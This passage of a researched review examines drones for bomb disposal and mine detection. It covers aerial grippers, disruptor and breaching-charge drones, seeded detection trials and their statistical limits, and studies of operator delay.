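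A gripper takes up some of a drone's payload capacity, and its weight shortens the flight. *Target Chase, Wall Building, and Fire Fighting* (2022), an account of one team's drones at a robotics competition, describes a large drone that lifted bricks and flew for about 20 minutes on its batteries. Its magnetic gripper hung from four telescopic rods that held it rigid only when a brick pulled on them. When the gripper touched down, the rods slid up and let it shift sideways, so the contact did not hinder the drone as it leaned into a gust. A bomb squad using a similar drone would have about 20 minutes to fly out, aim, make any second attempt and fly back.

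### A flying gripper for moving IEDs

The most detailed research on a drone for this job is probably Kremer's (2022) doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *Design and Control of a Flying Gripper and Manipulator*. Kremer planned a drone that picks up an IED and places it somewhere safe, such as a blast-proof container, while an operator supervises from a distance. He objects that ground robots can weigh up to 500 kg, struggle with stairs and station platforms, and make the operator control every joint separately.

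Kremer knew of only a few earlier papers on the subject. One proposed a flying arm with flexible fingers, and another proposed a drone that drops a small robot to set off the explosive. A third combined a flying manipulator and a winch with a YOLO detector.

His own plan makes the large assumption that someone has already identified the object as an IED and decided that it is safe to move. It also assumes that the object weighs less than the drone can carry and lies in plain view, within reach. Deciding whether an object is safe to move is a large part of a bomb technician's job. The drone would do none of that work, so the thesis is mainly about transport.

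Kremer tested the parts of the system in very different ways:

| Part | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | On a bench, pulling on fixed cylinders | Holds with about 10 N, or 15 N with a stickier membrane |
| Gripper on a drone | Laboratory flight with a human pilot | Picked up, carried and released a dummy object |
| Object detection | On a small computer of the kind the drone would carry | 15.6 milliseconds per picture, for a brightly coloured object |
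| Arm | Equations of motion, in simulation | Remained a design |
| Flight planning and force control | Simulation | Completed one disposal mission |

Kremer designed two versions of the arm, each meant to lift up to 2 kg at a reach of half a metre from a drone with a 6 kg payload. At full stretch, 2 kg would produce twice the torque in the example above. One version kept the heavy motors at the base and drove the joints with belts, so that little weight moved with the arm. It would have weighed 3.4 kg, leaving 600 g for the camera and everything else once the drone lifted a 2 kg bomb. Kremer preferred the other version, which had a motor in each joint, because he could buy reliable industrial parts for it, even though it put more weight far from the drone's centre. He also derived equations that treat the drone and arm as a single body whose balance shifts as the arm moves.

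The gripper is a soft silicone bag, 8 cm across and partly filled with polystyrene beads. When the drone presses the bag onto an object, the beads flow around it. A pump then sucks out the air, the beads lock together and the bag stiffens in that shape. Kremer, Rahimi Nohooji and colleagues (2022), in *TRIGGER*, give the grip as the sum of three forces:

holding force = interlocking + suction + friction

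This suits a drone because the bag grips from any horizontal direction and cushions the first contact. It also tolerates poor aim, though the two accounts differ on how much. Kremer and colleagues cite earlier research in which an error of up to 60% of the bag's radius, which would be 2.4 cm here, did not weaken the grip. The thesis gives 60% of the diameter, or 4.8 cm. The smaller figure is safer to use because it has a source.

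In bench tests, Kremer pressed the gripper onto a smooth cylinder 4 cm wide, let it harden and measured the force needed to pull it off. He did this eight times at each of six pressing forces. Pressing with about 2.5 N was enough for the full grip of 10 N when the bag was two-thirds full of beads, but it took about 6.4 N when the bag was 90% full. The lower figure matters because a drone that pushes hard against an object can lose its balance. An additive that made the silicone softer and stickier raised the median grip to 15.4 N, though the stickiness fades with age and dust.

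A force of 15 N would hold about 1.5 kg at rest. The bag had nothing to lock around on the smooth cylinder, so it might grip an object with edges or a neck better. But the cylinder was clean and firmly fixed, and a device on a street may be neither. This type of gripper cannot hold large flat surfaces.

The bag takes more than four seconds to harden and shrinks as it does so. The drone therefore has to sink with it and keep pressing against the object, or the beads lock before they have surrounded it. In the flight test, a human pilot did this by feel, flying a small six-rotor drone with the autopilot helping to hold position. The gripper started to close automatically once its sensor registered about 2.5 N. The pilot then flew to the drop zone, released the object by remote control and landed the drone on its stiffened gripper. The gripper worked on a flying drone, but Kremer gives neither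 a success rate nor position errors for the flight.

### The automated mission, in simulation

Kremer calls it virtually impossible for a pilot to keep track of the pressing force by hand, so he set out to automate the approach and the grasp. His software detects objects by colour, and he used a brightly coloured dummy to make detection easy. Actual IEDs often look like everyday items. For those, he suggests the operator could mark the object in the camera image and the software could follow it, which leaves recognition to the specialist.

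The planning software looks about 2.6 seconds ahead, in steps of a tenth of a second, and keeps recalculating as the drone moves. Each time, it searches for the commands with the lowest total cost:

J = J_P + J_T + J_G + J_R + J_U

J_P rises when the target leaves the camera's view, and J_T rises when the drone is far from its goal or flying at the wrong speed. J_G penalises flying low unless the drone is almost directly above the target. J_R rises when the drone is near obstacles, and J_U rises with control effort, a proxy for energy.

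This method, called model predictive control, produces compromises. An obstacle only adds a penalty, so in principle the software could fly the drone too close to a pillar if that reduced other penalties enough. Kremer noticed that the penalty for being far from the goal could grow until it outweighed all the others, so he capped it by giving the planner a nearer, temporary goal. This makes a bad compromise less likely but still possible.

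Once the gripper touches the object, a separate controller takes over. A sensor measures the contact force 100 times a second, and the controller raises or lowers the drone to hold the force steady.

Kremer tested the whole system in a simulated parking garage. The software started with the position of a 200 g cylindrical IED, accurate to within half a metre, and refined it with the simulated camera. The drone flew around pillars and cars, descended onto the device at about 6 cm/s, gripped it, carried it to the disposal site and returned to its starting point. All the obstacles were stationary, and Kremer had entered their positions by hand.

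The controller's target pressing force was 2 N, slightly less than the 2.5 N needed for a full grip in the bench tests. This hardly matters for a 200 g device, but it would for a heavier one. The simulated gripper also forms a rigid connection with the object once it has closed, so the run could not have shown the bag slipping on wet or dusty metal. The simulation showed that the pieces of software work together, but it provides little evidence about picking up real objects.

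Specialists would still have to identify the device, judge whether to move it and describe the scene to the software. The operator had only a text terminal with limited control, and Kremer lists a graphical interface as future work. The gripper sits directly under the drone, so the propellers would hit a wall before the gripper reached an object lying against it. An arm would solve this problem, but the arm was not part of the flight.

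*Constrained trajectory optimization and force control for UAVs with universal jamming grippers* (Kremer, Rahimi Nohooji and Voos, 2024) develops the planner and force controller further, again only in simulation. Its aim differs from that of the earlier thesis, which says that automation in bomb disposal should take some of the mental load off the operator and that a slow, reliable approach is preferable to a fast one. The paper aims to remove the human operator from the loop, on the grounds that depending on a person limits how far aerial grasping can scale up. That is a reasonable argument for material handling, one of the uses the paper names, where a drone might lift the same kind of object all day. A bomb squad usually deals with one device at a time and gains little from scale, so the thesis has the better argument for bomb disposal.

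### Flying arms since 2025

Other laboratories have since flown drones to perform tasks like the one Kremer simulated, using harmless objects. In *Prespecified-Performance Kinematic Tracking Control for Aerial Manipulation* (2025), a drone took an object from a pillar in 11.8 seconds, with a final position error of 1.26 cm and a standard deviation of 0.81 cm. That error would usually be small enough for Kremer's gripper, even with the stricter tolerance of 2.4 cm.

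Speed and repeatability have improved too. *Prior Evolution and Task Alignment for Aerial Grasping* (2026) reports two continuous runs in which a flying arm completed eight manipulation tasks in 69 seconds and twelve in 72 seconds, without a failure. However, 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in seven at the usual 95% confidence level, and a bomb squad could not tolerate even an occasional dropped object.

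*FlyAware* (2026) deals with objects of unknown weight. Its software uses camera images to estimate how an object will change the drone's balance, then adapts after the grasp. The researchers flew 20 trials with each of eight objects, once with a standard autopilot and once with their method, which reduced the average position error by about 17%. The improvement was about 9% in a harder test, where the drone pulled in its arm to carry an object through a gap 40 cm wide. It faced a 5 m/s side wind shortly before the gap.

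Many results of this kind depend on equipment that a bomb squad wouldn't have. *Aerial Manipulation with Contact-Aware Onboard Perception and Hybrid Control* (2026) reports that most demonstrations take place indoors, with external motion-capture cameras tracking the drone's position. Outdoor systems often rely on satellite positioning or surveying instruments, and the few that use only their own sensors have mostly done coarse work with large objects. The paper's goal is to control both movement and contact force with onboard sensors alone. This matters for a device on the third floor of a damaged building, where satellite signals are weak and nobody can go in first to put up cameras.

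*Fly-by-Code* (2026) is useful because it records individual failures. AI coding agents write the program that controls the drone and its arm, with feedback from cameras and physical contact. The drone opened cabinet doors, took out a bottle and put it in a basket. In one failed trial, the software misjudged the basket's position, and a hammer struck the rim and fell outside. In another, the gripper held a bottle too low, and the bottle blocked the drone's wrist camera. With an explosive device, either mistake could injure someone. An operator who had lost the wrist camera would also need another view, perhaps from a second drone, to decide what to do next.

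The range of tools is also growing. *AeRSoM* (2026) describes a part-rigid, part-soft arm whose operators can quickly switch between a gripper, a camera probe and a bolt installer. The team used it to grasp a power transmission line, touch a wind turbine blade, insert pegs into holes and drive screws. *Aerial GRIPPER* (2026) notes that small size and payload still limit what simple grippers can hold. Its 0.37 kg gripper doubles as the landing gear, an idea Kremer had also used, and this leaves room for longer fingers. None of these machines was built for explosives, but they suggest that a drone in good conditions can now realistically lift a small, light object that is known to be safe to move.

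### Firing a disruptor from the air

A disruptor works from a distance, so a drone that carries one doesn't have to touch the device. The main problems are aim and recoil. SteelRock Technologies and Chemring Technology Solutions combined a heavy-lift SteelRock drone with a Chemring disruptor originally meant for a ground robot or for a technician to place near the target. The companies had been trialling the prototype for 18 months when Liam FitzGerald-Finch, SteelRock's director of operations and a former bomb technician, described it in an interview with Airforce Technology.

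The disruptor fires a projectile forwards and water backwards at the same time. If the two carry equal momentum, the recoil cancels out, and FitzGerald-Finch says it effectively does. He considers the sudden loss of weight more difficult, since the disruptor carries nearly a kilogram of water at one end. A 10 kg drone that suddenly loses 1 kg still has the lift for its old weight, so it accelerates upwards at about 1.1 m/s². It also tips if the water was off-centre. FitzGerald-Finch says the flight controller compensates so quickly that the operator barely notices the shot.

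This is plausible, given how fast such controllers react, but the claim comes from the maker. The interview gives no figures for how far the drone moves, how many shots were fired or how many hit, and it mentions no use against a live IED. Kremer's gripper is a much less ambitious tool, but outsiders can check far more of his claims about it.

FitzGerald-Finch is frank about aiming, which he names as the biggest challenge along with tilting the disruptor. The water leaves straight out of the back, so in some mounting positions it would shoot through the drone's own propellers. The control software was accurate to between one and three degrees, which he calls quite a margin of error, because some of the projectiles work at up to 30 m. The size of the miss follows from the distance:

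miss = distance × tan(aiming error)

At 30 m, an aiming error of one degree puts the shot half a metre off and three degrees about 1.6 m off, enough to miss a suitcase. At 2 m, the same errors put it about 3.5 to 10 cm off. Flying closer therefore improves the aim, but it also brings the rotors' wind closer to the device and puts the drone at greater risk. SteelRock was working to reduce the error, and the operator could use a camera with an aiming mark and optional lasers.

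FitzGerald-Finch called the drone "certifiable, not certified". SteelRock was designing it to meet a high military aviation standard, and each customer would then pay for certification under its own country's rules. He saw a market in mine clearance as well as among military bomb-disposal teams.

### Cutting a wire

There appears to be no public record of a flying drone cutting a wire on an explosive device, in a laboratory or in the field. Ground robots can carry cutters, and Kremer describes their operators taking a device away or trying to defuse it on the spot with the robot's arm. The closest aerial research is probably *AeRSoM*, in which a drone grasped a power line but did not cut it. A power line is also far thicker than the wiring in a small device.

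Precision is part of the difficulty, since an error of 1.26 cm is about six times the thickness of a 2 mm wire. It may not be the decisive part, though, because *CAPTURER* mentions specialised flying systems that have inserted objects with millimetre accuracy.

The harder problem comes after the tool reaches the wire. Once the jaws close, every gust that moves the drone pulls on the wire. An operator with a ground robot can stop the motors, study the camera image and ask a colleague, but a drone has to keep flying. The drone could land beside the device and work from there, which would avoid most of the problems of hovering. It would then be, in effect, a small ground robot that can fly over rubble, though it would need a flat place to land and would still have to fly close to the device.

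Cutting also differs from gripping because it can't be undone. If a gripper comes in at a bad angle, the operator can usually withdraw it and try again. On an IED, the responder doesn't know what each wire does and can't tell from its colour, since the builder may have used whatever wire was available. Some devices may explode when a wire is cut. A cut can also leave a device dangerous while making it look safe.

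The operator therefore has to find out how the device works before cutting anything, and looking at the outside is rarely enough. If a technician has to walk up to the device to place an X-ray plate, a cutting drone spares them only the later trips. A disruptor breaks the device apart, so nobody has to choose which wire to cut, but it can also cause a detonation. A cutting drone therefore looks less useful than one that could place an X-ray plate or carry a disruptor to the device.

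### Carrying a charge to an obstacle

*Soldiers test drone-delivered breach capability* (Clyne, 2026) describes a test in Idaho on 22 June 2026 in which engineers of the Oregon Army National Guard used a drone to place explosives on a wire obstacle, not an explosive device. In gusts of 25 miles per hour (11 m/s), the heavy-lift drone carried a Bangalore torpedo, a long tube of explosive for clearing barbed wire, to the obstacle and released it. The drone landed at a safe distance, the soldiers took cover, and the explosion opened a lane through the wire.

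The tactic was meant to avoid the danger of the normal method, in which soldiers run forward to place the charge. US Army planners assume 50% casualties for a deliberate breach. The battalion's working group found no earlier use of the tactic in the US Army, and the battalion's commander said the idea came mostly from watching Ukraine.

The team increased the risk in stages. It started with a dummy of the same size and weight, moved on to limited live tests and then flew the complete charge. In every test with live explosives, the drone placed the charge and the soldiers decided when to detonate it. They used a physical line that unspooled behind the drone, because jamming might block a radio trigger or set it off early.

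According to the report, the drone, called the Mule 28, weighs about 20 kg and can lift about 90 kg. If so, disposal drones could carry far more than the 1 kg that Kremer's could. But with a full load, the formula above gives a downward wind of more than 20 m/s below the Mule's eight rotors, which would be a risk over a device that might react to movement.

Clearing an obstacle is also easier than disarming a bomb. The engineers knew what the obstacle was and where it stood, and wire does not explode when something lands on it. They wanted an explosion and were working on a firing range. A badly placed charge would probably have left a poor gap in the wire. A bomb squad in a town is usually trying to prevent an explosion. In disposal work, a closer match is a munition on open ground that a clearance team has identified and decided to destroy where it lies. A drone could plausibly carry the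 charge there, although the team would need to place it accurately and confirm afterwards that nothing dangerous was left.

The drone carries an AI processor, but the June test did not cover autonomous breaching. First Lieutenant Andrew Lucas, who helped lead the project, named autonomy as the next step. He imagines sending a drone to rough coordinates, where it would recognise the wire and place the charge by itself. Christopher Dye, the head of the manufacturer, Lorica Technologies, has the same goal for the next version. One advantage, according to Lucas, is that such a drone would need no radio link for an enemy to jam. But without a link, the operator couldn't call the drone back if, for instance, someone walked up to the wire. Keeping the detonation under separate human control, as the soldiers did in June, would still let a person stop the explosion.

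## Field trials with planted targets and staged demonstrations

The Idaho test was a demonstration, because it showed that a drone can carry a charge to a wire obstacle and release it there but did not measure how often the drone would put one in the wrong place. A trial with planted targets would have counted failures as well as successes. Press releases tend to call both kinds of event a "trial", so the quickest way to tell them apart is to check whether the number of misses is reported.

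### A seeded minefield in Oklahoma

The broadest comparison of sensors comes from a test field in Pawnee, Oklahoma, which the Demining Research Community, an American non-profit, runs with Oklahoma State University. SPH Engineering, a company that flew magnetometers there, says the field measures 25 by 10 m, with items on the surface or buried up to 20 cm deep. The ground is an old explosives range full of small metal fragments, which can disturb magnetic maps. *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation* (Baur and Nitsche, 2025) counts 143 planted items, including 31 grenades, 27 anti-personnel mines, 25 projectiles and 7 IEDs, all inert. The total also includes 11 pieces of scrap metal and 8 control holes.

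Universities, companies and the non-profit collected 34 sets of data at the site between June 2023 and June 2024. Baur and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques*, a preprint without peer review, compare the results:

| Target | Method | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| On the surface | Colour camera on a drone | 94.8% |
| Iron or steel | Handheld metal detector or magnetometer | Over 95% |
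| Plastic | Handheld metal detector or magnetometer | Under 10% |
| Buried plastic | Radar on a cart | 55.6% |
| Buried plastic | Radar on a drone | 18.2% |

Baur concludes in his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, that colour photography from a drone is the cheapest and most accurate way to find surface targets, but that handheld metal detectors still work best for buried ones. Someone must therefore still walk the field to find buried mines, so drones have not yet replaced the most dangerous part of the job.

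The 94.8% is the share of visible items that left some trace in the image, not the share that a search would find. Under the scoring method that Baur and Nitsche describe, an analyst looks at each item's location in the image and decides whether anything there differs from the background. If so, the item counts as an "anomaly". It counts as "identifiable" if it has a recognisable shape and size, and as "unique" if an analyst could hardly confuse it with anything else. Their 2025 analysis left out items that soil or plants covered completely, and the number of visible items ranged from 31 to 143. A rate scored this way is closer to an upper limit for a search, because an analyst or a program searching an unknown field would still have to notice the traces.

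Only 45.4% of the targets in the colour images were unique. The PMN-1 mine, for instance, is a short black cylinder that looks like a hockey puck from above at most resolutions. On a former battlefield, an analyst who flagged everything resembling a PMN-1 would send clearance teams to a lot of rubbish. Baur and Nitsche acknowledge that judgments of uniqueness depend on the analyst's expertise and on which similar objects the analyst has seen. Baur created the test field and helped devise the scoring, so the comparison would be more convincing if a second group scored the same images.

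Baur and colleagues link the drone radar's low score to its flight height, but the two tests differed in other ways too. According to the Demining Research Community's catalogue, the cart carried a 400 MHz radar over one plot, while the drone carried another make of radar half a metre above a second plot. The samples may also have been very small. The percentages fit 5 targets out of 9 for the cart and 2 out of 11 for the drone, which would give 95% confidence intervals of about 21% to 86% and 2% to 52%. The drone's radar is probably worse, but the size of the difference is unclear.

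### Counting what the software finds

*Modeling the Effect of Vegetation Coverage on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles-Based Object Detection* (Baur, Dewey and colleagues, 2024) reports how many munitions detection software found in nine settings. The software found 95 of 100 on dirt, 77 of 100 on a mixture of grass and dirt, 65 of 100 in a field of flowers and 55 of 100 in high vegetation. Across all nine settings, it found 591 of 751, or 79%.

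The researchers also estimated detectability from the height and density of the plants. For an object 4 cm high in the high vegetation, the average estimate was 78%, but the software's detection rate was 55%. On gravel, where plants tall enough to hide such an object covered less than 2% of the ground, the estimate was 99%, but the software found only 60 of 75 munitions (80%). Plants therefore can't explain all the misses. On gravel, the munitions may have looked too much like the stones around them.

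### Seven teams in Ukraine

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) set a harder test in central Ukraine in May 2024. Its staff laid 27 real munitions, emptied of explosive, in 1.44 hectares with trenches and varied vegetation to imitate a confirmed minefield. They laid six more in another 5.75 hectares to imitate a suspected one. The densities were one target per 530 m² and one per 9,600 m², compared with one item in less than 2 m² at the Oklahoma field. Seven organisations each had two days to survey both areas.

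Crowther and Shepel (2024), in *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine*, give percentages for the denser area. The percentages fit 14 metal and 13 plastic items, of which 18 lay on the surface and 9 underground, so it is possible to work out the probable counts:

| Team | Sensors | Reported rates, with probable counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cameras only | Surface 78% (14 of 18), plastic 62% (8 of 13), metal 57% (8 of 14) |
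| 5 | Cameras, magnetometer, pulsed electromagnetic scanner | Metal 50% (7 of 14), buried 44% (4 of 9) |
| 7 | Cameras, magnetometer | Metal 71% (10 of 14), buried 67% (6 of 9), plastic about 54% (7 of 13) |

On these counts, Team 7 found 17 of the 27 items and Team 4 found 16. Team 4 was better at finding surface items, while Team 7's magnetometer probably helped it find buried ones. Between them, the seven teams found every surface item and 60% of the buried ones, but none could reliably detect buried plastic. The combined result is a good argument for using several sensors together, though no clearance organisation could afford to have seven teams survey each field.

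Crowther and Shepel call the detection rates high and say that combined sensors can "reliably identify" munitions that are metal or on the surface. That seems generous, since the best team missed about ten of the 27 items. The test may also have been easier than a real field, because the range's rules prevented staff from laying the munitions until the day before testing began. Crowther and Shepel suspect that fresh soil and dead plants revealed some of the buried munitions, and they recommend leaving targets in place for at least a week in future tests. Scrap metal on the range also distorted the false alarm rate, which makes the detection rates harder to judge.

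Four of the seven organisations never surveyed the larger area, because of faulty equipment, strong wind or wartime flight bans, one of which lasted a whole day. One team that did survey it found the only butterfly mine in the 5.75 hectares with the help of AI object recognition, which is impressive, but a single mine is too small a sample to show how reliably the method works.

### The 87% result from Hungary

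Safe Pro Group, an American company, sells software that searches drone images for about 150 types of munition. *Landmine Recognition*, a news item relaying an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that the software found 87% of the munitions scattered over a test range in Hungary. It does not give the number of munitions, the false alarm rate or the name of the organisation that ran the test.

The precision of a detection rate depends on the number of munitions in the test. Finding 13 of 15 gives a rate of 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 98%. Finding 87 of 100 gives the same rate, but the interval narrows to between 79% and 93%. The Hungarian result is plausible, but outsiders can't check it until someone publishes the number of munitions and the name of the tester. Scientific American quotes a similar figure of about 90% for drone detection of landmines. Baur told the magazine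 that the method is less comprehensive than a manual search because nobody goes through the land inch by inch.

The software takes about half a second per image, compared with three minutes for a human reviewer. Safe Pro has also developed a heat map that shows how likely the model is to detect explosives in each place. Grass usually scores higher than dense bushes. An analyst could use such a map to see where a lack of detections is only weak evidence that the ground is clear. But the map needs to be tested with planted targets, to check that the software finds more of them in the places marked as easy.

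Safe Pro's system also took part in a US Army live-fire exercise in 2026. Defense Advancement's *AI Edge Technology Demonstrated for Mine Detection in U.S. Army Exercise* reports that it identified live scattered mines there. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safe Pro Group AI system delivers real-time mine detection* adds that the company draws on 2.6 million drone images and 47,000 confirmed detections from Ukraine as training material. A detection rate can't be calculated from confirmed detections alone.

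### How many targets a trial needs

Suppose a system finds all 36 targets in a trial. A system that really finds only 92% of targets would still get a perfect score about once in 20 such trials, because 0.92 multiplied by itself 36 times is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the perfect score therefore supports only a detection rate above about 92%. For any number of targets found without a miss:

lowest supported rate = 0.05^(1 ÷ number of targets)

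| Targets found, none missed | Lowest detection rate supported |
|---|---|
| 6 (UNDP's sparse area) | 60.7% |
| 27 (UNDP's dense area) | 89.5% |
| 36 | 92.0% |
| 143 (as many as the Oklahoma field's items) | 97.9% |
| 748 | 99.6% |

The highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score is approximately 3 divided by the number of targets. Even if the team in Ukraine had found every target in the dense area, it could not have shown a detection rate of 90%.

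Mine-clearance specialists often quote a benchmark of 99.6%, which they usually trace to United Nations standards from the 1990s. It was a target for the share of mines and munitions that a team removes from a piece of land after all its searching and checking, not for one sensor on one flight. A drone that finds 87% of surface munitions could be very useful if people with metal detectors follow it. Even if the drone found 99.6% of the surface munitions, the buried ones would remain.

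Proving such a rate in the field would be expensive. Planting 748 targets would take about 40 hectares at the density of UNDP's imitation minefield and more than 700 hectares at the density of the sparse area. A single miss would raise the number of targets needed to nearly 1,200. Organisers can save money by moving a few dozen munitions between flights, which tests more positions and backgrounds but not more types of munition.

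The formula also assumes that all targets are equally hard to find and that each result is independent of the others. Real targets differ, so a trial with 748 steel mines on short grass would show very little about plastic mines under bushes. Demonstrating 99.6% separately for four types of mine on three kinds of terrain would require 12 × 748, or almost 9,000 targets. No published drone trial has used close to that many. It is more realistic to report each combination separately, with the number of targets, and accept wide margins of error.

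Estimates of the false-alarm rate also depend on sample size, measured by the area searched rather than the number of targets. A system that raises no false alarms over 1.44 hectares could still average about two per hectare, or about 200 needless inspections on a 100-hectare farm.

### Robots and cordon drones in Britain

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research arm, has published far less data than UNDP. Its work in this field goes back at least to a two-week NATO event where companies and universities tried out mine sensors on drones (ASDNews, *UK Research Into Mine Detecting Drones Could Change Land War*, 2023).

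In February 2025 the ministry announced the results of a four-day trial of bomb-disposal robots (ASDNews, *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation*). Ground robots, including four-legged "robot dogs", climbed stairs, inspected IEDs and fired disruptors at them. They also opened and closed doors autonomously. Drones used AI to detect threats and people and to monitor the safety cordons. Bomb-disposal operators praised the equipment and gave Dstl feedback for the next phase.

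The ministry said the robots opened doors autonomously and the drones autonomously detected threats and people. It did not explain who aimed the disruptors or whether an operator approved each shot, although human approval matters most at the firing step. It also published no success rates for the robots, so nobody outside the trial knows how many doors they failed to open or how many shots failed to disable a device.

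The cordon drones could take over a tedious job that sentries now do. Dstl expects them to speed up operations and reduce disruption to the public. Their success depends on two unpublished error rates. If the software overlooks someone inside the cordon, the team may fire a disruptor with that person in range. If it keeps mistaking dogs or sentries for intruders, the team has to keep stopping, and the street stays closed for longer.

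A seeded trial of cordon monitoring would be fairly cheap, since the targets could be volunteers who enter the area at random times, some of them under trees or through back doors. The organisers would need to record how long each alert took as well as which entries the system missed. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 90 m in a minute, so an alert a minute late may be of little use.

### The 2026 British mine-detection trial

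Dstl's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, published in April 2026, describes a larger trial with 33 Engineer Regiment, an army unit for explosive disposal and search, at its base in Essex. Over several weeks, the organisers placed dozens of replica mines and munitions on varied terrain. Small drones sent sensor data to army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the objects. According to New Atlas' *AI-powered drones make mine clearing faster and safer*, the sensors included colour and thermal cameras and magnetometers, and the work is part of a British programme called Project Ground Area Reconnaissance and Assurance.

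The software helped with search and identification, and soldiers worked with its results. Dstl didn't publish a detection rate, a false alarm rate, or figures for how often operators corrected the software and how much time they saved, even though it claims faster work as one of the main benefits. New Atlas reports that the technical details are classified, so the lack of figures doesn't imply poor results. The organisers planted the objects themselves, so they could presumably have counted the misses, and the army may well have those numbers.

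Using "dozens" of replicas would limit what the trial could prove, because even finding 60 out of 60 objects would support a detection rate of only about 95%. Replicas are also a weaker test than UNDP's emptied munitions, especially for a magnetometer if the replicas lack the steel of real munitions. Dstl planned further trials during 2026 to guide the purchase of equipment that soldiers could use in the field.

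### Retraining a detector during operations

Dstl also reported that the trial demonstrated rapid retraining, in which people update the AI models to recognise new threats or cope with a new environment. According to New Atlas, this can start when an operator notices an unfamiliar threat on the screen and uploads the picture and other data to the model. Such retraining is needed because a detector's performance can vary with the environment. In tests by Lekhak and colleagues, the highest mAP of any detector was 91% on Italian ground but only 80% on American ground.

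To teach a network to recognise a new object, developers usually add labelled pictures of it and briefly train the existing network further, so that it keeps most of what it has learned. The pictures should show the object from several angles and on different backgrounds, because if every picture of a new mine shows it on sand, the network may partly learn to recognise sand.

Retraining a network mainly on new pictures tends to make it worse at recognising the old objects, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old pictures into the new training set reduces this problem. Labelling mistakes are another danger, particularly when a tired operator has to name an object from a blurred image. A mine that both the software and the operator overlook never becomes a training picture, so operators' uploads may do little to improve detection of the objects that are hardest to see.

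Dstl's claim would be much easier to judge with figures for how many pictures and hours the retraining took. The most important figures would be the detection rates for the new and old objects before and after retraining, measured on ground that appeared in none of the retraining pictures. Each update also changes the detector slightly, so the last trial's results no longer strictly apply. A unit could retest the detector on a fixed set of images after each update and occasionally fly it over a seeded field. Crowther and Shepel recommend a permanent or semi-permanent test site for Ukraine, which would suit this purpose well.

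### Demonstrations in Belgium, Germany and Florida

In September 2023, a drone and two ground robots searched for mock IEDs and munitions in rural and urban settings in Belgium, coordinating their movements autonomously. The trial was part of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Explosive Devices (AIDED), a programme supported by the European Defence Agency that cost €1.55 million, according to Savage (2023) in the defence publication Janes. The machines carried ground-penetrating radar, depth cameras, laser scanners and a device that identifies materials by vaporising a tiny spot with a laser and analysing the light given off. Savage put the technology's maturity at level 3 to 4 on the usual nine-level scale, which roughly means it had worked in a laboratory.

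According to Janes (2023), the agency acknowledged that moist soil, heat and the vehicles' own movement made the sensors less sensitive, and that autonomous navigation also caused problems. It announced no detection rate. A follow-up project called AIDEDex was due to begin that December.

Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, has concentrated on flying the sensor well. Its *Autonomous Drone Technology for Safe Explosive Ordnance Disposal* describes AutoDrone, which follows preset routes 50 cm above the ground at 3 to 5 m/s and tags its measurements with precise satellite positions. Geophysicists then examine the data for possible munitions. Not counting turns and battery changes, a drone flying at 4 m/s along lines one metre apart would cover 1.44 hectares in an hour, the area of UNDP's imitation minefield. Flying this low suits a magnetometer or radar but leaves little clearance over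 tall grass and none over bushes.

A second version uses several drones with different sensors, and Fraunhofer IFF says the combined data allow it to detect non-metallic mines. The institute reports extensive tests of the basic system but has published no detection rates for either version. The Oklahoma results are a reason for caution, because the drone there also carried its radar at 50 cm and scored 18.2% on buried plastic. AutoDrone may use better sensors or software, but steady flight alone isn't enough to detect plastic mines.

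At Hurlburt Field in Florida, two US Air Force airmen compared a small drone with a tracked ground robot at a simulated casualty site. The drone arrived within seconds and was sending live video before the robot had covered half the distance, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force tests backpack drones to accelerate bomb disposal missions*, which relays an official report of February 2026. The airmen operated both machines. Drones of this type can avoid obstacles, follow a target and hold position with limited manual input.

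The route crossed open dirt and grass, where a drone was bound to arrive first. Its lead might have been smaller inside a building, where it would have to fly slowly between walls. Reaching the site is also only part of the job, so a more useful comparison would measure how long different crews using each machine took to find and correctly identify several hidden objects there. A team with both machines could fly the drone ahead to pick a route for the robot while the robot is still on its way.

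## Experiments on how operators supervise remote and automated systems

The comparison at Hurlburt Field showed which machine arrived first, but controlled experiments have studied what slows operators down and causes their mistakes. The experiments closest to bomb disposal used ground robots. Drone operators face the same problems with delayed video and video without depth, but a drone also moves up and down and drifts while its operator decides what to do, so these results may understate how hard the job is from the air.

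### Late commands and poor pictures

A remote operator sees the scene slightly late because the camera, radio and screen each add delay, and the operator's commands then arrive late too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the command delay in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*. Ten volunteers used a joystick to steer a simulated ground robot along a route while the researchers delayed the joystick commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100.

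Speed and accuracy first got significantly worse at delays between 200 and 300 ms. Leaving aside differences between volunteers, delay accounted for 67% of the variation in speed and 81% of the variation in how far the robot strayed from the route. Scalp electrodes picked up signs of greater mental effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, so the volunteers were probably working harder before their driving got worse.

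Chen and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, since neither speed nor brain activity changed significantly between 400 and 500 ms. This looks too lenient for disposal work, because accuracy had already dropped at 300 ms and the levelling-off at 400 ms may only mean that people could not compensate any further.

Flying slowly reduces the effect of delay. A drone approaching a device at 1 m/s moves 30 cm during a 300 ms delay. The drone in Kremer's simulation descended at 6 cm/s and would move less than 2 cm in that time.

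Operators may not notice how much a delay matters. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), a study of robots that steer instruments through blood vessels, participants' median confidence stayed at 6 out of 7 at all three delays tested. Confidence followed perceived video quality more consistently than perceived delay. Among the clinicians, however, shorter completion times correlated more strongly with less perceived delay (0.37 on average) than with better perceived video quality (0.18). Surgery differs too much from bomb disposal for the completion times to apply, but the mismatch between confidence and performance probably does. The display should show the picture's age, because an operator may be overconfident when the picture is sharp but half a second old.

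Picture quality can also drop suddenly. Cutting the data rate from 40 to 30 megabits per second lowered the median video rating from 4 to 1 out of 5. A drone's data rate could fall that much within a second or two of flying behind a thick wall.

### Flat pictures and narrow views

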